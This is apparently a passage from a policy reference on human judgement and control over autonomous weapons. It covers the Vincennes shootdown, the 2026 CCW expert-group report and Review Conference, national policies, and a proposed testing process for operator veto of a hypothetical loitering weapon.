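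The man who coordinated tactical information was now convinced that a fighter was approaching, and he called out a falling altitude whenever the voice circuit was free. Medical experts suggested that stress had led him to distort the data unconsciously to fit the expected attack, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed on the altitude reports without checking the readout in front of him. The captain was occupied with the gunboats and trusted this officer's advice.

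The gun battle was a common cause of several variables. It took up the captain's attention, filled the control room with noise and made an air attack seem more likely. A jammed gun forced the ship into sharp turns that threw books and equipment to the floor. The captain had also moved his best air defence officer into the adviser's seat and left a less experienced officer in that officer's old post. General George Crist, who headed the US Central Command, concluded that this change had in effect removed a double check.

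The recordings cast doubt on two common accounts of the case. Kahn and colleagues describe the crew as rejecting a correct identification by the Aegis combat system, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied accurate data on height and speed, which the crew misread or misreported. Puscas writes that the airliner was moving away from the ship, but the recordings show it approaching as it climbed. The data contained no sign of a dive towards the ship, though they did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, since military aircraft could use the same kind of code.

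If any single change could have prevented the shootdown, it was probably a check of the altitude just before firing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe disagreed, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its actual height. Crist's view seems somewhat more plausible. The captain had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire because he was waiting for electronic evidence that it was a fighter, which suggests that contrary evidence could have influenced him.

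The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison. Some of its crew took the aircraft for an airliner, and its captain judged it no threat. However, he was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying towards his ship. A second opinion from people under less pressure could have helped the crew of the Vincennes, though the captain's judgement does not prove that they should have reached the same conclusion.

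### Hindsight and missing records

Even the unusually good recordings from the Vincennes have gaps. Aegis did not preserve what the captain and his air defence adviser had on their displays, so investigators had to rely partly on the men's memories, which were unreliable. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles, but according to the US Department of Defense, the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell into the sea. Iran did not supply the flight recorder, and the published version of the report omits most of the rules of engagement.

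Hindsight also makes the correct clues easy to pick out. Readers know that the officer who said the aircraft might be commercial was right, but the captain heard him among many other reports. Both cases are famous because people died, and nobody knows how often the same combination of variables ended harmlessly. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two challenges were to commercial flights. To estimate how dangerous the combination was, researchers would also need to know how much time and information the crews had in the incidents that ended without a shot.

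### Too many interactions to map?

One objection to this approach is that the interactions are too numerous and depend too much on context. Twenty variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the same change can help in one setting and do harm in another. Greater distrust of the computer might have saved the Tornado, which the computer had mislabelled, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computer's data. A 1992 thesis, listed in The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, tried to analyse the Vincennes case with regression and correlation. Such methods can find patterns in the testimony, but a single event cannot show how the same variables would act on another ship.

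This is a strong objection to a complete map, but armed forces can reach some conclusions without one. If all five conditions are necessary, the chance that they hold together cannot exceed the lowest of the five scores. For a unit with an authority score of 0.1, that chance is at most 10 per cent, however the variables interact. If each condition fails for no more than 2 per cent of targets, the failures affect at most 10 per cent of targets in total, so all five conditions hold for at least 90 per cent.

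Where the scores do not settle the matter, an armed force can start with combinations that could bring a condition close to zero, that nothing else compensates for, and that could kill people before anybody corrects the mistake. The evidence so far suggests four:

- A short deadline, a label that nobody can check and permission to fire in self-defence, as in the Tornado case.
- An unverified report that reaches several people, whose agreement then looks like confirmation, as on the Vincennes.
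- A failed link that cuts both the picture and the stop command while the weapon carries on over a changing scene.
- A target quota in a unit whose reviewers cannot see how reliable the list is and pay a personal price for refusing.

Trials could then vary two or three of these variables together to measure how strongly they interact. This work is manageable, but a list of combinations based on past accidents and known designs will miss those that nobody has seen yet.

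CNA proposes that international discussions focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on process considerations such as human control. A count of mistaken attacks would include the effect of every interaction between the variables without anyone having to map it. But such attacks are often hard to detect, and some kinds are rare. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights would have given commanders very little warning, and a unit could have had a perfect record by luck alone.

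The objection remains strong for units with middling scores. If each condition holds for 80 per cent of targets, the share of targets that meet all five could be anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent, and a result from another system or another war will not narrow that range reliably. The unit would have to measure all five conditions on the same set of its own targets, during both busy and quiet hours.

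## What states have agreed so far and where they disagree

No international rule requires an armed force to measure the five conditions on its own targets. But governments have negotiated a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that names several of the variables behind those conditions. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument and leaves open whether it would be binding.

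Negotiators were still changing the report's text on the last evening, so earlier drafts are an unreliable guide to the final version. Transcripts such as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) cover much of the final week, but they come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. This section relies on descriptions of the clauses by the chair, delegations and campaigners, not on the report's own wording.

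### Which weapons the report covers

The elements begin by characterising a lethal autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, did this in much the same terms as the usual definition. According to the United Nations transcript, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record a few hours before adoption that the group understood the revised paragraph to apply based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. The Patriot would therefore seem to count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when its crew fires by hand.

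The chair also explained how the choice of target affects the classification. If personnel select a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation, a weapon sent against that group apparently falls outside the paragraph. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon determines which members to attack, the paragraph covers the weapon. Sari draws a similar distinction between a missile fired at one chosen radar and a Harpy that searches for any radar in its library.

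The paragraph does not cover decision-support software such as the duty officer's, so the text leaves out the setting where researchers know most about how people lose agency.

### What negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and followed the talks closely, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version drops references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It also says the text narrows the applicable law from all international law to IHL. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair described that law as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include more than IHL. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened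 the text. Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

The chair had already deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he did so because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. This problem will often arise when a text of undecided legal status restates existing law, and deleting the paragraph was the easiest solution. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia said it would have liked the text to address transfers.

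### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In August 2026 the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. Türkiye used the new phrase to describe the text just before adoption, and the United States did so a week afterwards, which is good evidence that the adopted text kept it. In the new phrase "human" qualifies only "judgement", and Portugal objected that control must be inherently human.

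Israel welcomed the change. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate, its delegate argued that the old phrase, read as a single concept, encouraged the idea that people must control the system continuously while it operates. In practice, she said, people might exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. On this view, a person judges whether the attack will be lawful, and control measures put that judgement into effect.

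Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one conditionally. Greece relied on a clarification that humans exercise the control, and Canada wanted the text to say that humans determine how much control is necessary. The draft also said that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", a phrase Italy later described as part of the agreed result. Bangladesh warned that the phrase should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural.

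Singapore opposed a proposal to go further by requiring people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the system's operation. Its delegate said this contradicted the notion of autonomy, and that nobody could meaningfully intervene in air defence when threats arrive within seconds. The ICRC took a middle position, agreeing that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself but saying that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

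The ICRC's reading fits the test used here fairly well, since the commander who sends a weapon to a freshly surveyed stretch of sea for half an hour would satisfy both. But the new phrase could also cover a much worse case, in which a staff officer judges an attack lawful from a week-old survey of a town and then sends a weapon over it, limited by a boundary and a six-hour timer. The officer has exercised both judgement and control, but the town may have changed since the survey.

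New Zealand was concerned, as was the ICRC, that a person might determine that an attack will comply with the law without anyone having to act on that determination. The issue is whether the outcome depends on the person's judgement, and neither word order settles it.

### The dispute over the four properties

The December 2025 draft did not mention predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. The chair's draft report of July 2026 included a clause on them, which ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treated as essential. In the last week, Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause. The draft asked people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan's delegate argued that they can do so only if they can anticipate what the system will do (predictability), and that their determination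 means something only if the system consistently behaves that way (reliability). Other clauses required individual accountability and effective investigation, and he thought neither was possible without traceability and explainability. He called the four concepts the "load-bearing connection" between the clauses on judgement and those on accountability.

Russia objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody knew how states would apply them in practice. Its delegate offered to work on definitions, separately or in the clause, but said that mentioning the concepts without defining them would be problematic. On 3 September the chair kept the clause and added wording on what the concepts required in this context. The report the group adopted the next night did not include the four words.

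Pakistan's case for predictability and reliability is strong, because a person who cannot anticipate a weapon's effects can only guess whether an attack will be lawful. The case for explainability is weaker, because accountability depends more on traceability. An investigator with the logs can show that a commander ignored a failed test, even if they cannot explain how a neural network scored a particular lorry.

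Russia was right that the group had no agreed definitions, and "explainability" can mean anything from a one-line reason to a full account of how a network works. But "control" and "judgement" are no clearer, and they stayed in the text. The group should have defined "explainability" rather than delete the clause.

By the chair's account, the remaining requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects. In the last week, the chair weakened this to ensuring that these can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. An accurate manual that no operator has read might satisfy the new wording, though it would not have satisfied the old one. Pakistan's argument also applies to the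 remaining requirement, since nobody can understand the anticipated effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. States that want to apply the requirement seriously will have to test for predictability and reliability, whether or not the text mentions them.

### Which of the five conditions have a clause

| Condition | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as negotiators described it |
|---|---|---|
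| Time to judge | Limits on how long the weapon operates, but no minimum time for a decision | No clause on time for a decision reported |
| Adequate knowledge | Effects that users can anticipate; tests, training and understandable interfaces | People can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects |
| Independent judgement | Measures against automation bias | A requirement of human judgement; the chair's summary does not single out automation bias |
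| Power over the outcome | Limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements; timely deactivation or self-destruction | A requirement of control, with supporting measures, some of which negotiators cut |
| Authority to refuse | None | None reported |

States have paid the most attention to knowledge and power. The adopted report probably has no clause on authority to refuse, since the draft had none and delegations spent the last week mostly cutting text. The nearest provision in the draft was on a responsible chain of command. Such a chain helps establish who must answer for an attack, but superiors in it can also overrule an officer who rejects a target.

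The only clause in the draft that relates to time is the limit on how long a weapon may operate. A short mission makes the commander's judgement less likely to be out of date, but it doesn't give anyone more time to make that judgement. The limit would not help an operator who has fifteen seconds to veto an attack while supervising eleven other weapons.

The text also lost some of the measures that support control during drafting. By the last week, the chair's text no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore the reference. If the request failed, the omission matters because a cap on engagements can greatly reduce the risk of a wrong attack, as in the launcher example. Panama later regretted that the adopted report lacked some of the guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice.

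France listed other missing elements, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Türkiye had referred to a clause on mission parameters a few hours before adoption, so negotiators may have removed the clause or cut it back that evening.

The ICRC also wanted two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would limit all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which would exclude, for example, a civilian bus that had carried soldiers. This second rule would protect the bus's later passengers even if no one was paying attention, so it would compensate for weak judgement rather than strengthen it.

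### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the conference open negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The proposal failed, and the parties gave the group of experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

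Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open. She recalled that the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It pointed to a resolution that the First Committee of the UN General Assembly had approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument (quoted in News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

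That figure is much higher than the number of states that had committed themselves within the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations in September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). Supporting a resolution in New York probably commits a government to less than accepting a particular text as the basis for a treaty. Either number would be enough to win an ordinary vote, but in the CCW a single objection can block a decision.

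Russia said in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, since IHL already applies in full. It regards human control as important for compliance but wants each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. Its delegate hoped for a new mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion.

The United States was less explicit about what the talks should lead to. It praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement and asked for a multi-year mandate, with subgroups on legal and technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that both countries opposed a binding agreement at the conference. Türkiye had already said on record that the group's work should not be a step towards one.

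Other governments were less committed to either side. France said that the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work with anything that could gain consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument and was open to combining it with political commitments. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatising emerging technologies.

The states that want a treaty have made progress since the previous Review Conference in 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new law at that time, and the conference agreed only to consider proposals and "possible measures" over ten days in 2022. The new mandate calls for the work to produce an instrument, but does not commit any state to accepting the result.

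If the next two years end without agreement, supporters of a treaty have other options. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, although that conference would probably also decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch has pointed to the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Such a treaty could be stricter, but the states that object most could stay out of it. South Africa supports a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere.

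### Duties that states already have or have accepted

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective should fail such a review. But the article does not mention operators, their workload or their orders. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. Türkiye and the United States are not parties to the protocol, and Türkiye accepted the GGE's clause on legal reviews only to the extent of its own obligations.

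States have not agreed on how this duty applies to software updates. The December 2025 draft would have had states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Pakistan thought such reviews mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia considered the clause superfluous because it thought legal reviews already covered these modifications. After adoption, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said that states needed more time to decide when and how to review modifications. A state that reads its duty narrowly might therefore not review a weapon again after an update.

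The United States has a more detailed national policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The version the Department of Defense issued in January 2023 requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It also requires realistic testing, training, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised defences of bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

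As written, these provisions support knowledge and power well. But the directive does not define how much judgement is "appropriate", and it gives no specific protection to an operator who refuses to engage. It is also a policy that the department can change without other states' agreement, as it did in 2023 when it replaced "traceable" feedback with "transparent" feedback.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy applies to military AI in general, including decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though Russia and China had not. The endorsing states accept, among other measures, that personnel should have enough training to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also accept that relevant defence personnel should be able to audit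 a system's methods and data, and that forces should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

Several of these measures would help the duty officer. But the declaration is not legally binding, and it sets up no body to check whether her government has carried out any of them. The Article 36 duty is binding, but its text does not mention her training or the screen she uses.

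### Common standards or national discretion

One argument for letting each state choose its forms of control is that no single form suits every weapon. Singapore's air defence example supports this, because a rule requiring a human decision for each shot could leave a ship defenceless. India adds that states face different security conditions, and Türkiye opposes any duty to share source code or training data. Canada holds that measures should depend on context and that states are not obliged to take all of them together. A rigid standard could also do less obvious harm. If a treaty required a person to approve every target, an armed force could comply by giving one officer 80 targets an hour.

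These are good arguments against fixed numbers and a single procedure, but they do not show that states should be free to leave a variable out altogether. The ICRC pointed out in the last week that the draft's measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some required only that users *can* limit a weapon, not that they do. It argued that diluting such general measures further would make them meaningless. Bangladesh feared that words like "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional. A state concerned about secrecy can still run tests and keep the results confidential.

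Austria argued for common standards, warning that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. Allied forces have a direct interest in such standards. The crew of the British Tornado in 2003 depended on the training, criteria and rules of an American battery, and British standards of human control could not have protected them from it. Common standards might also reduce the pressure on a commander to loosen limits because the enemy has done so. That would require some confidence that the enemy observes the standards, and the GGE's text includes no way to verify this.

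A common text also creates a risk that governments will treat a low minimum as sufficient. Panama anticipated this when it insisted that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing law. The adopted report would be a poor upper limit because it appears to contain nothing on authority to refuse and little on time.

Part of the disagreement would disappear if states agreed on what every force must specify and let each force choose the values. Every force would have to set a maximum duration for each mission, a maximum number of weapons per operator and a procedure for refusals, and keep evidence of why it chose them. A navy defending a ship and an army searching a town would then set very different limits. Russia would probably still object, because it wants each state to decide on the methods as well. Singapore and Canada would find such a text much easier to accept,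 because their objections concern feasibility and context.

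## A process by which states could identify the variables

A force that must set a maximum number of weapons per operator, and keep evidence for its choice, needs to study its own weapon and people. The fullest published guide to this work is the toolkit that Nadibaidze and Bode prepared in January 2026 for AutoPractices, a European research project. It contains 54 sets of practices for strengthening human agency, arranged by the nine stages of a system's life cycle.

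*Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025) explains how the project collected the practices. The team sent experts a questionnaire with open questions, interviewed some of them and sorted the answers into eight themes, such as training, testing and the option to intervene. The 49 participants included lawyers, soldiers, engineers and campaigners. The 21 who attended workshops could also comment on a draft.

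This method shows which practices experienced people consider important, but not how much any practice helps. The questionnaire mostly asked for each person's top three concerns or activities, and nobody compared units that follow a practice with units that don't. The coverage is also uneven. Nadibaidze and Bode label each practice by the parts of agency it supports, and a count of their labels gives 42 practices that help people understand a system, 41 that help them deliberate and only 27 that help them act on what they decide. None of the 54 headings mentions protection for somebody who refuses to approve an attack. The toolkit is most useful as a list of practices to examine, and each armed force would have to measure their effects itself.

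### Eight steps

An armed force could combine the toolkit with other existing practices in eight steps. The table's last column shows which parts come from published guidance and which are this reference's synthesis. The order of the steps is also a synthesis, and nobody has tested the whole process.

| Step | Who acts | What it produces | Existing practice | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the use and the decision | Defence ministry, future commanders | A page naming the place, targets, duration and decision-makers | Concepts of operations | Toolkit |
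| 2. List candidate variables | Operators, psychologists, lawyers | A list under the five conditions, with a measure for each variable | Cognitive task analysis | Synthesis |
| 3. Trace the decision from design to attack | Engineers, procurement staff, commanders | A record of who fixed what, and of how each command could fail | Life-cycle framework, hazard analysis | Toolkit; hazard analysis is synthesis |
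| 4. Examine incidents and near misses | Investigators from outside the unit | Counts of good and bad outcomes | Accident investigation, expert elicitation | Toolkit for data collection; the rest is synthesis |
| 5. Test in simulation | Independent test team | The share of planted errors that operators catch | Operational testing | Toolkit for testing with users; seeded errors are synthesis |
| 6. Set limits | Ministers, senior commanders, lawyers | Written limits, with reasons | Rules of engagement | SIPRI and legal scholars; the link to trial results is synthesis |
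| 7. Monitor in use | Operating unit, auditors | Logs and warning levels | Flight recorders | Toolkit; warning levels are synthesis |
| 8. Revise after updates | Independent test team | Confirmed or changed limits | Software retesting | Toolkit; the size of the retest is synthesis |

A hypothetical weapon can show what each step involves. An army wants to buy a loitering weapon that searches for mobile rocket launchers. The weapon circles over an area and compares vehicles with a stored profile. When it finds a match, it sends the operator an alert with a picture. Unless she stops it within 20 seconds, it dives and destroys itself along with the target. The manufacturer claims that one operator can supervise six of these weapons, with the unit launching a replacement whenever one strikes.

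### Defining the use and listing the variables

The ministry and the commanders who will use the weapon start by writing down where it will operate, against what and for how long. In this case they choose open farmland crossed by two roads, in daylight, for up to an hour. They also write down that the commander decides where and when to launch, and that the operator decides whether to let a weapon dive at a particular vehicle. If the army studied only the operator, it would miss the commander's earlier decisions.

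Defining the use can be enough to stop a project. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes the LOCAAS, a weapon the United States developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that fired and quickly moved away. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. Tests were successful, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link to an operator would have reduced the risk, but it would have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

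Operators, psychologists and lawyers then list the variables that could matter under each of the five conditions, for example:

| Condition | Candidate variables for the loitering weapon |
|---|---|
| Time to judge | Length of the veto window, number of weapons, radio traffic |
| Adequate knowledge | Angle and age of the picture, share of alerts that are wrong, display of uncertainty |
| Independent judgement | Length of the watch, how often recent alerts were right |
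| Power over the outcome | Signal delay, jamming, how long a "stop" command stays in force |
| Authority to refuse | Orders on when to stop an attack, who may overrule the operator, cost of a mistaken stop |

The list should include harmful habits as well as good practice, as AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239* recommends for decision support systems. If operators on night shifts turned off the alert sound, for example, a team that asked only about best practice would probably not hear about it.

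Cognitive task analysis helps find variables that nobody has thought of. It is a set of methods for learning what people notice and infer when they do a difficult job. In one version, the critical decision method, an interviewer asks an experienced person to recall a demanding case. The interviewer builds a timeline and returns to each decision, asking what the person saw, what she expected and what would have changed her mind.

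Nobody has used the new weapon yet, so the army interviews drone pilots who have hunted launchers. The pilots say they tell a launcher from a crane lorry by the launcher's support legs, which are visible only from the side, and that they usually watch for about 15 seconds before they are sure. The new weapon sends a single picture from above, so the army learns that the angle of view and the length of the video both matter. Experts cannot always say how they recognise something, so the researchers should check the pilots' account by hiding the legs in practice pictures and seeing whether the pilots do worse.

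### Tracing the decision from design to attack

Engineers, procurement staff and commanders next go through the life cycle and record who fixed each variable, when and why. Participants at the AutoPractices workshops practised this reasoning on an invented swarm of underwater vehicles. Its designers could let the vehicles choose which data to send, so that the operator would see only what the software selected, or have them send everything, which would delay the information. Either choice would reduce the operator's agency long before her first mission.

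The record for the loitering weapon shows that an engineer chose the 20-second window because a launcher can drive away quickly, and that nobody had asked how long a person needs to recognise a launcher. Experienced pilots need 15 seconds, so even an operator who sees the alert at once has only 5 seconds to spare.

A hazard analysis then looks for ways in which a command could fail. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats people and machines as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. Analysts take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to harm. For the operator's "stop" command, they find these:

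- She does not send it when she should, because an ambulance has pulled up beside the launcher since the weapon took the picture.
- She sends it when she shouldn't, and a real launcher goes on to fire.
- She sends it too late, because the signal takes 4 seconds and the weapon cannot pull out of the last part of its dive.
- It does not last long enough. The command cancels one dive, but the weapon keeps circling, matches the same lorry again and sends a new alert to an operator who is now busy.

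The last failure would be easy to miss in a laboratory, because the button works every time. Neither the software nor the operator has malfunctioned, which shows why it helps to examine people and machines together. But the method depends on the analysts' imagination, and the list does not show how likely each failure is.

### Examining incidents and near misses

Investigators can get some idea of likelihood from records of similar systems. These records should include near misses as well as accidents. The toolkit suggests collecting data on malfunctions and accidents during use, as flight recorders do in civil aviation. An armed force would also need to define a near miss, for example as any wrong alert that did not end in an attack.

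Suppose the army has exercise logs from an older drone with 400 alerts, of which 8 were wrong. Operators stopped 6 of the 8 attacks, but the investigators find that they stopped 2 of those 6 only because the shift was ending. The operators had therefore recognised only 4 of the 8 errors.

A record without wrong strikes may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a unit flies 100 missions without a wrong strike, its true rate of wrong strikes could still be as high as about 3 per cent per mission, because a unit with that rate would fly 100 missions without one about one time in twenty.

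The logs contain nothing about jamming, so the army uses expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates where data are missing. Each specialist separately gives a best estimate and a range that she is 90% confident contains the true value. The specialists also give ranges for test questions whose answers the organisers know. If only half of a specialist's ranges contain the right answer, she is overconfident, and the organisers can widen her ranges or give her estimates less weight. The specialists then discuss their differences and may revise their estimates.

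Estimates of how often the link would fail during an alert range from 5 to 40 per cent, and an average would hide this disagreement. The army would do better to plan for 40 per cent until it has measurements. Specialists with similar careers may also all be wrong in the same direction.

### Designing the seeded-error trial

A seeded-error trial measures directly whether operators catch mistakes. An independent team plants known errors among the alerts in a simulator and records which ones the operators stop. In half of the errors for the loitering weapon, the software has mistaken an object such as a crane lorry for a launcher. In the other half, the launcher is real, but an ambulance has stopped beside it or the crew is surrendering, and the software flags nothing unusual. The operators see the alert before they make a judgement, as they would in the field, whereas the West Point cadets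 answered before they saw any advice.

The team counts an error as caught only if the "stop" command would have reached the weapon in time. It also counts the correct attacks that operators stop, because an operator who stopped everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The army wants to know the effects of three variables, each with two settings. The veto window is 20 or 60 seconds, the operator supervises two or six weapons, and the display either shows or hides the software's uncertainty. This gives eight combinations. The trial can be efficient because every operator contributes to all three comparisons. Half the operators have the short window and half have the long one, and within each half the settings of the other two variables are balanced.

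The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose that the army wants to detect a fall in the share of caught errors from 80 to 60 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the "power" of the trial) of finding a real one. The number of trials in each of the two groups is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80

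where a trial is one planted error, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 per cent risk and 80 per cent power.

This assumes that all the trials are independent, as if a different person faced each error. In practice each operator will face several, and a careful operator will tend to catch most of hers. If each operator faces 10 errors and the correlation between her results is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of

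1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

which gives about 150 trials per group. The army could meet this with 32 operators, four for each combination. They would face 320 errors in total, 160 with each length of window.

Identifying interactions between variables requires far more data. The table assumes that operators catch 80 per cent of errors when the window is long, regardless of the number of weapons.

| What the trial should detect | Total trials if independent | Total with 10 per operator |
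|---|---|---|
| The short window costs 20 percentage points | 160 | 300 |
| It costs 10 points with two weapons and 30 with six | 610 | 1,160 |
| It costs 15 points with two weapons and 25 with six | 2,500 | 4,700 |

The trial in the last row would need about 470 operators, more than many armies could find. A trial of 32 operators that finds no interaction is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

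The army needs fewer trials if every operator works with both the short and the long window. Differences in skill between operators then largely cancel out, and about 70 trials per window are enough, provided that operators respond to the short window in much the same way. Using this design for the number of weapons as well would cut the 1,160 trials in the second row to about 550. But an operator who discovers an error in one session may be more suspicious in the next, so the team has to vary the order of the sessions.

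It is harder to choose how often the alerts should be wrong. Suppose that each weapon sends five alerts an hour in heavy fighting and that one alert in 50 is wrong. An operator with two weapons would have to work for 50 hours to encounter 10 errors. If the team makes one alert in 10 wrong, she needs only 10 hours, but frequent errors will probably keep her more watchful than she would be in war. A sensible compromise is to run the main trial at the higher error rate and test a smaller group at the realistic one, to see how much the results differ.

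### From results to limits

Suppose operators catch 80 per cent of errors with the long window and 62 per cent with the short one. They catch 79 per cent with two weapons and 63 per cent with six. They catch 73 per cent with uncertainty displayed and 69 per cent without it. The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The third is compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 18, so the army has not shown that the display is useless.

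The army chooses the 60-second window, two weapons and the display. Only four operators have worked with exactly this combination, so the army runs a second trial with 16 new operators. They catch 136 of 160 errors, or 85 per cent. Allowing for chance and for correlation between each operator's results, the true rate could plausibly lie between 77 and 93 per cent.

In 1,000 alerts, about 20 will be wrong. Operators would miss 3 of these at the measured rate and nearly 5 at the bottom of the range. If the link failed and the weapons carried on, nobody would stop any of the 20. Whether such numbers are acceptable is a legal and political judgement that cannot be settled by a trial. The figures cover only the kinds of error that the testers thought to plant.

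The three groups of controls that Boulanin and colleagues proposed for SIPRI and the ICRC give the army a good framework for its limits. For the weapon, the army sets a maximum duration of an hour and requires the mission to end if the link fails. For the environment, it allows only areas that the unit has surveyed within the past hour. For human-machine interaction, it adopts the settings from the trial and has engineers make each "stop" command permanent for that vehicle. SIPRI's scheme gives no numbers for these controls, so the trial supplies them. None of the three groups covers orders, so the army also writes a rule that nobody may punish an operator for a stop made in good faith.

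A stricter approach would forbid the veto arrangement altogether. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject a single standard for all weapons but also want to avoid leaving the choice to each state. They distinguish five levels of control, adapted from Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
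3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, but a person can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

By default, every weapon would have to meet one of the two strictest levels. States could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules, which would depend on what the weapon does, where it operates and how it works. For example, supervision with a veto would be enough for a system that only defends against objects such as incoming missiles, in a sufficiently structured setting. Amoroso and Tamburrini count loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons for more control, because these features make a weapon less predictable. They would rule out the fifth level except where the limits on space and time are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets.

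The hypothetical weapon loiters, looks for targets that nobody has located, and attacks. Under this scheme, its operator would have to choose each target herself, no matter how well she did in the trial. The experts Nadibaidze summarises also cite a veto as an example of how AI can constrain human decisions.

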